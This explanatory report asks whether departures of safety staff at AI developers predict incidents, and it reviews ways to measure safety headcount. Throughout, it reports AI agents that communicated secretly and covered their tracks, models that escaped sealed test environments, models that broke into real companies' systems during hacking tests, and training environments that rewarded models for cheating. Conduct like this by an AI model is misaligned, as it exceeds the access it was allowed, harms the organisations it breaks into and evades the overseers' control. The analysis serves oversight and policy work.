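The 2024 departures could still plausibly be connected to the attack, because agents that communicate secretly and try to cover their tracks are an early form of the problem that Superalignment set out to solve. In July 2026 the team would have been starting the fourth and last year of its plan. It might have developed better ways to detect such behaviour, but it might equally have spent those years on methods that did not apply to these agents. No public account of the attack identifies a tool or project that ended because of the departures and would have stopped it.

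The complaints about OpenAI's priorities have proved to be better evidence than the departures themselves. Leike wrote in 2024 that products were taking precedence over safety, and Robinson wrote in 2026 that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next. They had held different jobs and left more than two years apart, so their agreement makes it more likely that the pressure to release products was lasting. But Leike gave no date and did not mention isolated test environments, so OpenAI could not have learned from his warning which control would fail in July 2026. The warning could have given the board a reason in 2024 to ask how much testing time each launch allowed and who could extend it.

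## Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI compared

OpenAI's record alone can't show whether departures are a warning sign. If they are, developers that lose many safety staff should have more incidents, or worse ones, than developers that keep them. Four other large developers had failures that became public in 2026, but these companies disclose little about the size of their safety teams. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI named teams that work on technical safety but gave no staff numbers. xAI did not respond to the survey.

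### Anthropic

Two resignations at Anthropic drew attention in 2026. Mrinank Sharma left in February, in a week when, Barrett reported, safety researchers quit both Anthropic and OpenAI. Jacob Coxon left in September. In mid-July Anthropic was hiring for 32 safety and security posts, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026). Either a growing team or one that can't replace the people who leave could advertise 32 posts, and calculating a vacancy rate requires knowing how many posts the company funds.

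On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Their instructions described a closed simulation with no internet access, but they were online. Anthropic blamed this on a misunderstanding with Irregular, an Israeli company that tests how well AI models can hack. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in one of the institute's own tests.

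Nothing public connects Sharma's departure to these incidents, but there is better evidence that Anthropic's checks were overloaded. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company reviews its training environments, the practice tasks from which a model learns by trial and error. A flawed task can reward a model for cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could vet them, and people had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged. In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

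Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to the break-ins. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model attacked systems outside its test environment and misbehaved more than several of Anthropic's released models. The experiment is good evidence that flawed tasks can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence that they caused these break-ins.

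If Anthropic is right, too little checking contributed to an incident, but the shortfall arose because the work grew, and it could have happened even if no one had left. More reviewers might not have solved the problem, because some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The number of flagged environments awaiting a decision would have been a more useful warning than headcount, and Anthropic could have tracked it weekly.

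### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team has published more about its size than the other developers' teams have. In August 2024 it reported growing by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% so far in 2024, so it had almost doubled in about 20 months (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90). One member said that any figure from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on how the team was defined. That range excluded colleagues who worked on the safety of current models.

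The AGI safety team's next major update, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), gave no headcount. In 2024 the team did much of the company's work on severe risks, but Shah and Farquhar write that a huge number of teams across Google now share it. The team's headcount is therefore a much weaker indicator of Google's safety capacity than it was. The team could shrink while Google's total capacity grew, or grow while other teams neglected their share of the work.

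Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* describes how Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May 2026 during a test that Irregular ran. Gemini's task was to get information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In one run it cracked a password and entered the real company's service. In two others it searched for the name online, found other companies' login details in public repositories and used them. Google said that Gemini stopped by itself in all three cases after recognising that the systems were real.

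The AGI safety team's growth up to 2024 did not prevent these break-ins, but that is weak evidence about whether growth helps. Nobody outside Google knows how large the team was in May 2026 or whether its members helped set up the test.

### Meta

In October 2025 Meta cut staff who reviewed its products for risk. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that the company did not specify how many jobs it had cut. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number above 100. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote in a memo to staff that automated checks had replaced many manual reviews and produced more reliable results.

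These cuts are a poor measure of safety capacity in the sense used here because the reviewers worked on privacy and regulatory compliance, which is different from testing an AI model for dangerous abilities. Meta also cut 600 jobs from its AI division, Superintelligence Labs, in the same week. The AI division cuts would matter more if they included safety researchers, but it isn't possible to tell from that total or from Meta's overall headcount, which was 75,945 in June 2025 and about 78,000 when the company prepared another round of layoffs in May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

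In August 2026, Meta said that one of its models had broken into another company during a cybersecurity test. CTV News reported that Meta blamed Irregular for accidentally giving the model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a person familiar with the matter who said the model had changed the other company's internal systems.

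The job cuts came about ten months before the disclosure, so the timing is consistent with a leading indicator. But no known mechanism links a smaller privacy team to a badly configured hacking test. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also raised Meta from sixth place to fourth between their winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, partly because it had published a more detailed safety framework.

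### xAI

By February 2026, half of the founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left. Musk, who had earlier overseen deep cuts to X's safety staff, said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to make the company faster. Former employees gave a different account, which The Decoder summarised from The Verge in *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said many people had grown disillusioned with the company's lack of safety standards and with its chatbot Grok's focus on sexual content. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company".

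Grok had already generated sexualised images of children by the time of these departures. A leading indicator has to come before the harm, so the departures of employees who left because of what Grok was already producing came too late to serve as one. The founders were not a safety team, so their departures are evidence about xAI's management but little evidence of how many people tested Grok.

The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and gave the company an F. xAI did not answer the survey, so it may have safety staff whom outsiders can't see. The former employees' accounts make that less likely, although they are anonymous and come from people who had left. If xAI had almost no safety staff, turnover would not be a useful warning sign there, because the company would have almost no safety staff to lose.

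### The five developers in one table

The table also includes OpenAI. The grades are the Future of Life Institute's overall grades from July 2026, which seven reviewers based on evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Developer | Safety headcount | Departures and cuts | Incidents made public | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kokotajlo, August 2024: about 16 AGI safety staff, down from about 30 | Team leaders in 2024 and July 2026; three dismissals and Robinson's resignation in October 2026 | Engadget, September 2026: agents hacked RubyGems in May. OpenAI, July 2026: agents attacked Hugging Face | C |
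| Anthropic | Total unknown. OECD, July 2026: 32 safety and security posts advertised | Sharma, February 2026; Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026: break-ins at three organisations. UK AI Security Institute, August 2026: unauthorised actions online | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | AGI safety team, August 2024: 30 to 50 people | Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*: former members now work at other developers | Engadget, September 2026: break-ins at three companies in May | C |
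| Meta | Total unknown | Radical Compliance, October 2025: more than 100 privacy and risk staff | CTV News, August 2026: break-in at one company | D+ |
| xAI | Future of Life Institute, July 2026: no evidence of a meaningful team | The Decoder, February 2026: half of the founders | The Decoder, February 2026: sexualised images of children | F |

All five developers had at least one incident, so a warning sign cannot be tested by checking which developers had one. An observer who raised the alarm about OpenAI and xAI because of their departures would appear correct about both but would have missed the other three. An observer who raised the alarm about every company would have caught all five. Showing that this second observer was merely indiscriminate would require counting false alarms among developers without incidents, and the table includes no such developers.

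A more varied result would not have helped much. If two of the five companies had high turnover and those same two were the only ones with incidents, the match would be perfect, but it would still occur by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two companies out of five. Researchers usually want that probability to be 5% or lower, and five companies split this way can't reach that level, however well the indicator works.

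Readers can't rank the five companies by the staffing columns either. These columns combine a former employee's estimate, a list of resignations, layoffs in a compliance department and the loss of company founders, none of which is a turnover rate for a safety team.

The dates give little support to the idea that departures are an early warning. OpenAI's agents hacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages for programmers, two months before the head of Safety Systems said he was leaving. Coxon left Anthropic after the break-ins, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. Sharma did resign before Anthropic's disclosure, but many other events also preceded it, so the order alone is weak evidence.

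### Severity

Comparing the severity of the incidents might distinguish the developers where a yes-or-no answer can't, but it is difficult to choose a scale. The attack on Hugging Face was far worse than the others by the number of agents involved. Meta's model reportedly altered another company's systems, while Google said its model had caused no harm. Grok's images harmed children and came from a product in public use, which makes them hard to compare with a hacking test that goes wrong.

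Counting victims is not much better. Google and Anthropic each had three break-ins and Meta had one, but Google's three came from repeated runs of the same test, so an analyst could reasonably record them as three incidents or as one.

The cause of an incident may be a better indicator of oversight than the damage. Anthropic's models already had internet access, so they didn't have to escape. According to Anthropic, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models used an unknown vulnerability to get out of a sealed test environment. A competent engineer could find and close an open connection with a routine check before every test. Containing a model that finds new vulnerabilities is a research problem, and even a company with a full and experienced team may still fail at it. If staffing predicts incidents at all, it should be better at predicting those that a routine check would have prevented.

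The companies also describe their own incidents. Google told The Wall Street Journal that it did not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment because the model had stopped. Anthropic wrote that its break-ins revealed alignment failures, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The difference may reflect both the models and how strictly each company judges itself.

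### Who looks and who tells

The public record contains only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the organisations its models entered knew of the break-ins until the week of the announcement. Anthropic found them after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. Anthropic examined more than 141,000 test runs (Fouda, 2026).

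Three break-ins in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. A developer whose models broke in at the same rate would have about an 81% chance of finding no break-ins if it examined only 10,000 similar runs. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but break-ins probably cluster in badly configured tests, which makes a small search even less reliable. Searching 141,000 records takes people or good monitoring tools, which a depleted team may lack.

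Google's case shows how much public knowledge of incidents depends on a developer's decision to disclose them. Google learned of the May break-ins at the end of July and decided they did not require a public announcement, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reported that Google confirmed the break-ins in September, after The Wall Street Journal published the story.

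In between, the record wrongly suggested that growing safety teams prevent incidents. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an incident database entry of 10 August, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but not Google. That week, Google was the only one of the four without a known break-in, and also the one with a published record of safety team growth. This apparent evidence disappeared when the Journal's story came out, though nothing about Google's staff had changed.

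xAI may be another example. It is absent from these accounts of hacking tests that went wrong. If only such break-ins counted as incidents, the company with the weakest reported safety staff would have the cleanest record of the five. It may have contained its models better, but it may also have run fewer tests, examined fewer records or disclosed less.

### The shared testing contractor

Anthropic, Google and Meta all traced their break-ins to tests in which Irregular had left models with internet access. OODA Loop's *Meta AI Model Hacked Outside Company, Adding to Concerns Over Rogue Bots* adds that several of the incidents involved the same benchmark, a standard set of hacking tasks. Engadget and Hindustan Times also link Irregular to incidents at OpenAI, but an internet connection left open by mistake would not explain an escape from a sealed environment.

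If one contractor's mistake led to break-ins at three developers, those three cases are closer to one observation than to three, and the comparison of five companies has about three independent cases. The number of staff at Irregular who set up and checked the tests may have mattered more than the number at any developer, and the developers' personnel records don't include Irregular's staff.

The developers were still partly responsible for the break-ins. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that for most tests it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It now wants evaluators to verify before every test that the environment is isolated and to monitor the model while it runs. A developer with enough staff could have insisted on these checks earlier. But none of the three developers did enough to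 prevent a break-in, so they do not differ on this outcome in a way that staffing figures could explain.

Outside testers were also short of time and resources. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published shortly after the Hugging Face attack, some said they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often shared limited access with other testers and reached their usage caps before finishing a thorough evaluation. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary. The outside testers a developer relies on could fall further behind even if it doubled its own safety staff.

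### Company-wide retention figures

Investors and data firms publish retention figures for whole companies, but these don't replace the missing turnover rates for safety staff. SignalFire, for example, estimated two-year retention and ranked Anthropic above DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, but safety staff are such a small minority at these companies that they have almost no effect on the average.

A developer with 2,000 employees, 100 of whom work on safety, could report an overall retention rate of 80% whether it kept all its safety researchers or lost half of them. In the first case, 79% of the other employees would have stayed, and in the second, 82%, a difference too small for an outsider to notice.

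A low retention figure may also have nothing to do with safety. Engineers leave for better pay, and Meta's layoffs reduce its retention whether or not they affect anyone who tests models. The estimates also exclude transfers within a company, and they describe people hired years before the incidents of 2026, at companies that have since grown and reorganised. Anthropic's first place in SignalFire's ranking is not evidence that it kept the people who might have checked Irregular's test environment.

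### Researchers who move between developers

Safety researchers who leave one developer often join another. Farquhar and Shah write that many former members of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team still work full-time on safety, including at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Dylan Scandinaro likewise moved from Anthropic to OpenAI.

Adding up departures from several companies does not measure the industry's safety capacity, because people who leave one company may do safety work at another. Suppose one developer has 30 safety staff and a second has 20, and three people move from the first to the second. The first team shrinks by 10%, the second grows by 15%, and their combined staff stays at 50. If each of five developers lost three safety researchers to the other four, newspapers could report 15 departures in a year even though the industry lost nobody. An industry-wide measure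 would have to count only people who leave safety work altogether and compare their number with the number of newcomers to the field.

When a safety employee moves from one developer to another, the remaining staff at the first may not know how a safeguard works or why a past test failed, and the employee can't legally take all of that knowledge to a competitor. The employee also needs months to learn the second company's systems. So a move usually lowers the industry's safety capacity for a while, even though the total headcount stays the same.

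Where departing safety researchers go also affects safety capacity. Three experienced researchers would probably add more to a team of five than to a team of 50. If researchers all move to the developer with the best safeguards, the total headcount across developers stays the same, but the weakest developer gets weaker, and an incident can happen even if only one developer is weak. A researcher who joins a government institute reduces the developers' total headcount, but may then test models from several of them.

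In an assessment of a single company, a safety researcher's departure counts as a full loss, because the company's models get less checking whether the researcher joined a competitor or retired.

### Emergency reassignment

A company short of people for urgent safety work can borrow them from other teams faster than it can hire. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

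ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the engineers' reassignment as one of the changes that followed the break-ins. According to Anthropic, the effort began in early April, almost four months before the company disclosed the break-ins, and most teams had finished by early summer. Because the reassignment came first, it shows that managers already thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, rather than how the company responds to an incident.

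An emergency of this kind may be a better warning than resignations, because the people who declare it know the workload. But it is ambiguous, because a company that never interrupts its product work may either have its risks under control or be ignoring them.

Borrowed staff would also distort the usual measures. In the invented company with 3,000 employees and 30 safety staff, suppose 150 engineers join the safety team for three months and then return to their old jobs. The safety share rises from 1% to 6%, then falls back to 1%. The safety team's average headcount over the year is 67.5, so if nobody else leaves, its turnover is 222%. An outsider might mistake the end of a successful project for mass resignations. Counting temporary staff separately would prevent this.

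The extra staff hardened Anthropic's own systems, but the company acknowledged that the work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the break-ins occurred. An outsider who saw 150 engineers arrive in April would have had good reason to think that Anthropic's defences were improving, which was true of most of them.

Anthropic set strict exit criteria that each team had to meet before its members returned to their previous jobs. Unlike a headcount, such criteria show whether the work is finished. If one had required checking every outside test environment, the company might have found the open connection before its models used it.

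After the break-ins became known, Anthropic responded partly by pausing work. It stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Pauses reduce the amount of checking needed, so they narrow the shortfall in checking without adding staff. They also take effect immediately, whereas an engineer from a product team first has to learn what to look for.

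## Attempts to collect safety staffing figures from AI developers

The Future of Life Institute has asked AI developers three times how many people work on their technical safety teams. Each time, only one company gave a number. Other outsiders have estimated staffing from online profiles, publications and job advertisements, and governments have started to regulate how developers manage severe risks. None of these efforts has produced a reliable figure for the whole safety staff of a large developer.

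### The Future of Life Institute's survey

In the survey for its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks companies about teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, such as testing for dangerous abilities or studying what happens inside a model. It requests each team's name, mission and approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers. It asks companies to count each person only once, in their primary team.

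This avoids double counting but blurs the difference between FTE and headcount. An engineer on a product team who spends two days a week on safeguards may not be counted, while a safety researcher who spends two days a week on product launches may count in full. The question also leaves out non-technical staff, including managers who decide whether a model is safe to release.

The table shows the answers in the three editions that included the question.

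| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Described teams, no number | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| Anthropic | No survey response | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey response | Blank | Blank |
| Meta | No survey response | No survey response | Named teams, no number |
| xAI | 4 | Blank | No survey response |
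| Z.ai | "company confidential" | 20–30 | 10+ |

Participation in the survey grew from three of seven companies to five of nine, but the number that gave a staffing figure stayed at one. Google DeepMind's staffing cell is blank in the 2026 edition, though the company answered other questions in detail, writing, for example, that it had fully implemented its safety framework. It probably chose not to answer, since the same cell was blank in December 2025. The 2026 blank could also be an editing mistake, because OpenAI's column in that edition contains a passage about Google's 3.1 Pro model.

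Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, reported fewer safety staff in the latest edition than in the one before, but the two figures differ in scope and may not reflect a real drop. The earlier figure, which the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025, was 20 to 30 people across three teams working on evaluation, safety and post-training. Post-training shapes a model's general behaviour, so much of that team's work may have had little to do with safety. The 2026 figure, "10+", covers only a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety. It also has no upper limit, so 25 people would fit both figures.

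xAI's answer in July 2025 was more specific. It told the Future of Life Institute that three people worked on safety research and model improvements, and one on product safety. When the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team a year later, xAI had stopped answering, so the survey can't show whether those four people were still there.

OpenAI's 2026 answer may have been out of date by the time readers saw it. It named Johannes Heidecke as one of two leaders of its safety research, but the press reported in July, the month the answer was published, that he was leaving. The answer was the same as in December except that it added Preparedness to the list of teams and projects. The same wording could have applied even if OpenAI had gained or lost dozens of researchers in between.

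In July 2025 the institute advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". Without staffing figures from before and after, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did so. In 2026 OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, but the list doesn't show how many people worked on them.

Companies may also have little reason to answer. Critics can easily attack a figure as small as xAI's four people, while a list of eight teams sounds substantial. The institute also treats participation in the survey as a sign of transparency, and in December 2025 it listed Google DeepMind's completion of the survey as progress even though the staffing answer was blank. Giving credit for each answer separately would create a stronger incentive to supply the number.

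### Estimates from professional profiles

After AI companies declined to give her staffing figures, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to find them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people who worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up about 3.4% of the four companies' estimated total of more than 11,000 employees. Olson (2026) published the figures in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

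Glass.ai's count could be too high or too low. It included fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Glass.ai also considered people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", whose duties are hard to judge from a profile. People who have left a company may still appear as employees months later. But the search would have missed people without a public profile and those who don't mention safety in theirs. The share would be 2.5% if a quarter of the 373 did not belong in the count, and 6.8% if Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff.

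OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson the estimates were too low but again declined to provide their own. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of its employees whose day job is reducing risk.

A 2025 count of the whole AI safety field gave a much lower figure for Anthropic, about 40 technical safety staff, along with 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Different definitions probably explain more of the difference at Anthropic than hiring does, since the two counts were only about six months apart. The field count covered teams working full-time on technical safety research, while Glass.ai included people who keep AI tools secure or prevent harm to users' mental health.

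The field count estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on related work such as policy, compared with 400 in total in 2022. Its author used an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate their staff numbers. For Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the author partly inferred the numbers from published research. The count left out people who do safety work at organisations without a safety label, but included some whose work was only loosely related to safety. Apart Research appears twice in the list, once with 10 people and once with 40.

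Profile counts would be more useful if someone repeated them monthly with the same method. If Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic fell from 119 to 95, for example, that 20% drop would be worth investigating even if the true numbers were twice as high, as long as the search missed the same proportion of people each time. Profiles often include start and end dates, so a repeated count could also separate people who joined from people who left. But safety staff who hid their profiles after publicity would look as if they had left.

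Olson argues that the companies' refusal to give figures suggests safety might not be the priority they claim. The refusal is weak evidence because, as she points out, AI companies are secretive about most of their work. Anthropic has never given the Future of Life Institute a number and has the highest grade in its index, while xAI gave one and later received a failing grade.

Her column also gives an example of how headcount can be a poor measure of results. About a dozen of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of the work on protein folding that led to a Nobel Prize. Small groups may sometimes produce important results in safety research too, but watching thousands of AI agents or testing every new model probably depends more on the number of people available.

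### Estimates from publications

Publications show what researchers produce, but only if the company lets them publish. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety, then estimated how the share of safety publications changed over time. The share seemed to be rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but was clearly falling at Anthropic.

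A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included. Including them could change the result considerably. If a company publishes 20 posts on its main blog and eight are about safety, the safety share is 40%. Adding 20 safety posts from another site raises it to 70% (28 of 40). If only the main blog is counted, a company that moved its safety research to a new site would appear to have stopped doing it.

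Most research on making the leading models more capable also stays private, so these shares can't show how a company divides its researchers' time. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share. Finke acknowledged that his method counts every publication equally and suggested weighting each one by its number of authors.

Counting authors would give a closer estimate of staffing but would introduce other errors. A paper may list students and outside collaborators, and a researcher who appears on six papers could be counted six times. People who run tests before a launch may never appear on a paper.

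### Estimates from job advertisements

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the jobs that leading developers advertised in early March 2026. The analysis has no separate category for safety. Research made up 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

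These percentages describe the mix of jobs on offer. If a company advertises 50 research jobs out of 500 and a year later 50 out of 700, the research share falls from 10% to 7% although the number of research jobs hasn't changed. The authors also warn that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that a single advertisement could lead to one hire, ten or none.

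Job advertisements may be better at showing how much work is coming. In March 2026 Anthropic was recruiting for several roles that involved building training environments, and by that spring it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Anyone who read the advertisements could have asked who would check the new environments. However, this clue is much easier to spot in hindsight, and Anthropic may have been hiring reviewers as well.

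### What the law requires

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes two sets of rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs.

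The EU code comes closest to regulating the size of safety teams. Its measure on resource allocation requires management to ensure that the people responsible for severe risks have appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. It doesn't set a minimum headcount or require developers to publish theirs. The AI Act allows the European Commission to request information it needs to check compliance, so the AI Office could ask for staff numbers and workloads.

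SB 53 requires developers to explain their internal governance, but not to say how many people carry it out. New York's RAISE Act similarly relies on written safety plans and incident reports, and does not centre on staffing. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which could reveal more if the auditors look at staffing. However, an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own plan would have little reason to count the safety team unless the plan made a commitment about staffing.

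A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020 requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe its workforce, including its total number of employees, if this is important for understanding the business. The description also covers any staffing measures the company's managers focus on, such as retention. If a developer with 6,000 employees went public, investors would learn that total, but not whether 60 or 600 of those people worked on safety, unless the company considered that important enough to include.

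The frameworks often do not name a senior person in charge of risk. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores are based on what the companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

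A developer could make staffing a condition in its framework. For example, it might promise that if a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability, six qualified people will have at least four weeks to test it before release. Such a promise would cover time and expertise as well as headcount, and an auditor could check it much more easily than a promise of "appropriate" testing.

SB 53 may discourage such promises, however. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A precise staffing promise is easy to break, so a cautious lawyer would prefer a vague one. The maximum fine for one violation is also less than the annual cost of two people on the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of Preparedness.

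The state laws may not last in their present form. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a leaked draft of a federal bill that he says Anthropic had been circulating. By his account, the bill would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. This would override most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Wiblin does not discuss staffing figures, but such a law would remove the most obvious state rules to which a staffing requirement could be added.

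### Confidentiality

Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that the size of its safety teams was confidential, but gave a range five months later, under its new name. xAI and Google DeepMind's AGI safety team have also released figures. These disclosures make it hard to argue that a total must always be secret, though companies may have good reasons to keep some staffing details private.

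Detailed figures could reveal a company's plans. If a developer reported that it had just moved ten people to a team that studies the safety of robots, competitors would learn that it was probably building a robot. But developers already reveal more than this in their job advertisements. Denain and Hutcheson found 15 open roles at OpenAI for a consumer device and inferred that it would probably be portable and have a camera. A company that discloses this much to hire engineers has a weak case for hiding the total number of people who work on safety.

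### Poaching

A developer may withhold staffing figures to avoid making its safety staff easier for competitors to hire. The total number of safety staff would hardly help a recruiter, who needs names and can already get them from LinkedIn or published papers. Turnover is more sensitive, because if a company reported that 40% of its safety team had left in a year, rivals might guess that the rest were unhappy and try to hire them.

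Publicity about departures could also make it harder to hire replacements, so publishing a high turnover rate might make the underlying problem harder to fix. But Wiblin argues that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear losing the staff they need. That fear gives managers a reason to deal with the problem before the next figure is due. Applicants also have a legitimate interest in knowing how many of their predecessors left.

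Merging small teams and publishing figures late would reduce these risks. A report that combined all teams of fewer than ten people would not reveal that only one person knows how to run a particular test. Delayed figures would be less useful to recruiters, but also less useful as a warning.

### Disputed definitions

Anthropic's objection that safety is not confined to one department is harder to answer. Suppose a developer has 100 people in its safety teams and 400 other engineers who each spend 10% of their time on safety. It could truthfully report 100 people, 140 FTE or 500 contributors. If 20 people then left the safety teams and the other engineers raised their safety time to 15%, the total would still be 140 FTE (80 + 60). The effect on safety would depend on what those 20 people knew and whether the engineers really spent the extra time.

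A developer could report both the number of people in dedicated safety teams and an estimate of the time all its staff spend on safety. In this example, the first figure would fall by 20% while the second stayed the same. Readers would know that the company had spread the work more widely and could ask how it measured the engineers' time. A developer that changes a definition should also restate the previous period's figures under the new one, so that readers don't mistake a reorganisation for new hiring.

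Disagreement over definitions is a weak reason to withhold a figure, since a developer can explain what the figure includes. Anthropic could have told Olson how many people it counted and which jobs it included, and her readers could then have compared that figure with the 119.

### Regulators, auditors and combined totals

Confidential reporting to a regulator would answer most objections about secrecy and poaching. A developer could submit monthly figures on how many people joined, left or moved between teams, along with funded vacancies and the number of tests due. The regulator could check the figures against payroll, as Medicare does for nursing homes, and ask follow-up questions, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner did with X. The public would have to trust the regulator to act on the figures. The US Navy had detailed figures on its crews before the collisions of 2017, but they did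 not lead it to change how it used its ships.

Outside auditors could find out what the people listed as safety staff do. They could interview staff, compare job titles with the work recorded in internal systems, and check whether anyone had the time and skill to complete the tests a framework requires. These checks would address the problem of definitions better than any questionnaire. They would take longer, though, and depend on what the company allowed the auditors to see and publish. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, for example, restricts publication of what Apollo learns from employees.

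Combined totals for several developers would protect individual companies but could hide the change that matters most, a large loss of safety staff at one developer. If five developers had 100 safety staff each, and one lost half of its team while the other four each grew to 115, the total would rise from 500 to 510. An industry total is more useful for deciding how many researchers universities should train.

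The most practical arrangement is probably to combine monthly figures for a regulator, periodic audits, and a yearly public report from each developer on its safety headcount and turnover. The public report would come too late to warn of a sudden loss of staff, but it would let outsiders check claims like OpenAI's statement to Olson that its safety team was "large and growing". The monthly figures could serve as a warning if the regulator decided in advance how large a drop would lead it to ask questions.

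## Measuring oversight when AI systems do part of the work

Even an accurate monthly count of safety staff would leave out the checking that AI systems do and the extra work they produce for people to check. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. By the company's own measure, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" work when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

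Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics to track this kind of automation, and five of them relate to staffing. The last two columns of the table give the paper's ratings of how easy each figure would be to collect and how much harm or embarrassment its release could cause.

| Metric | What it records | Who could collect it | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers, by team | Companies, from personnel records; outsiders, from public profiles | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
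| Time allocation | Share of researchers' time that goes to each activity | Companies, with software that outsiders could build | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-generated work with defects, by level of review | Companies | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as whether to release a model | Companies, with surveys that outsiders could design; governments, in confidence | Low to moderate | High |
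| Compute distribution | Computing power that goes to each activity | Companies; governments, in confidence; outsiders, roughly, from spending | Moderate to high | High |

### Headcount misleads in both directions

Chan and colleagues point out that a fall in the number of researchers could indicate automation and could also reduce oversight capacity. But they do not expect headcount to fall steadily as automation advances. Until AI can do the whole job, it may make each researcher more valuable, so a company could automate most of its research while still hiring.

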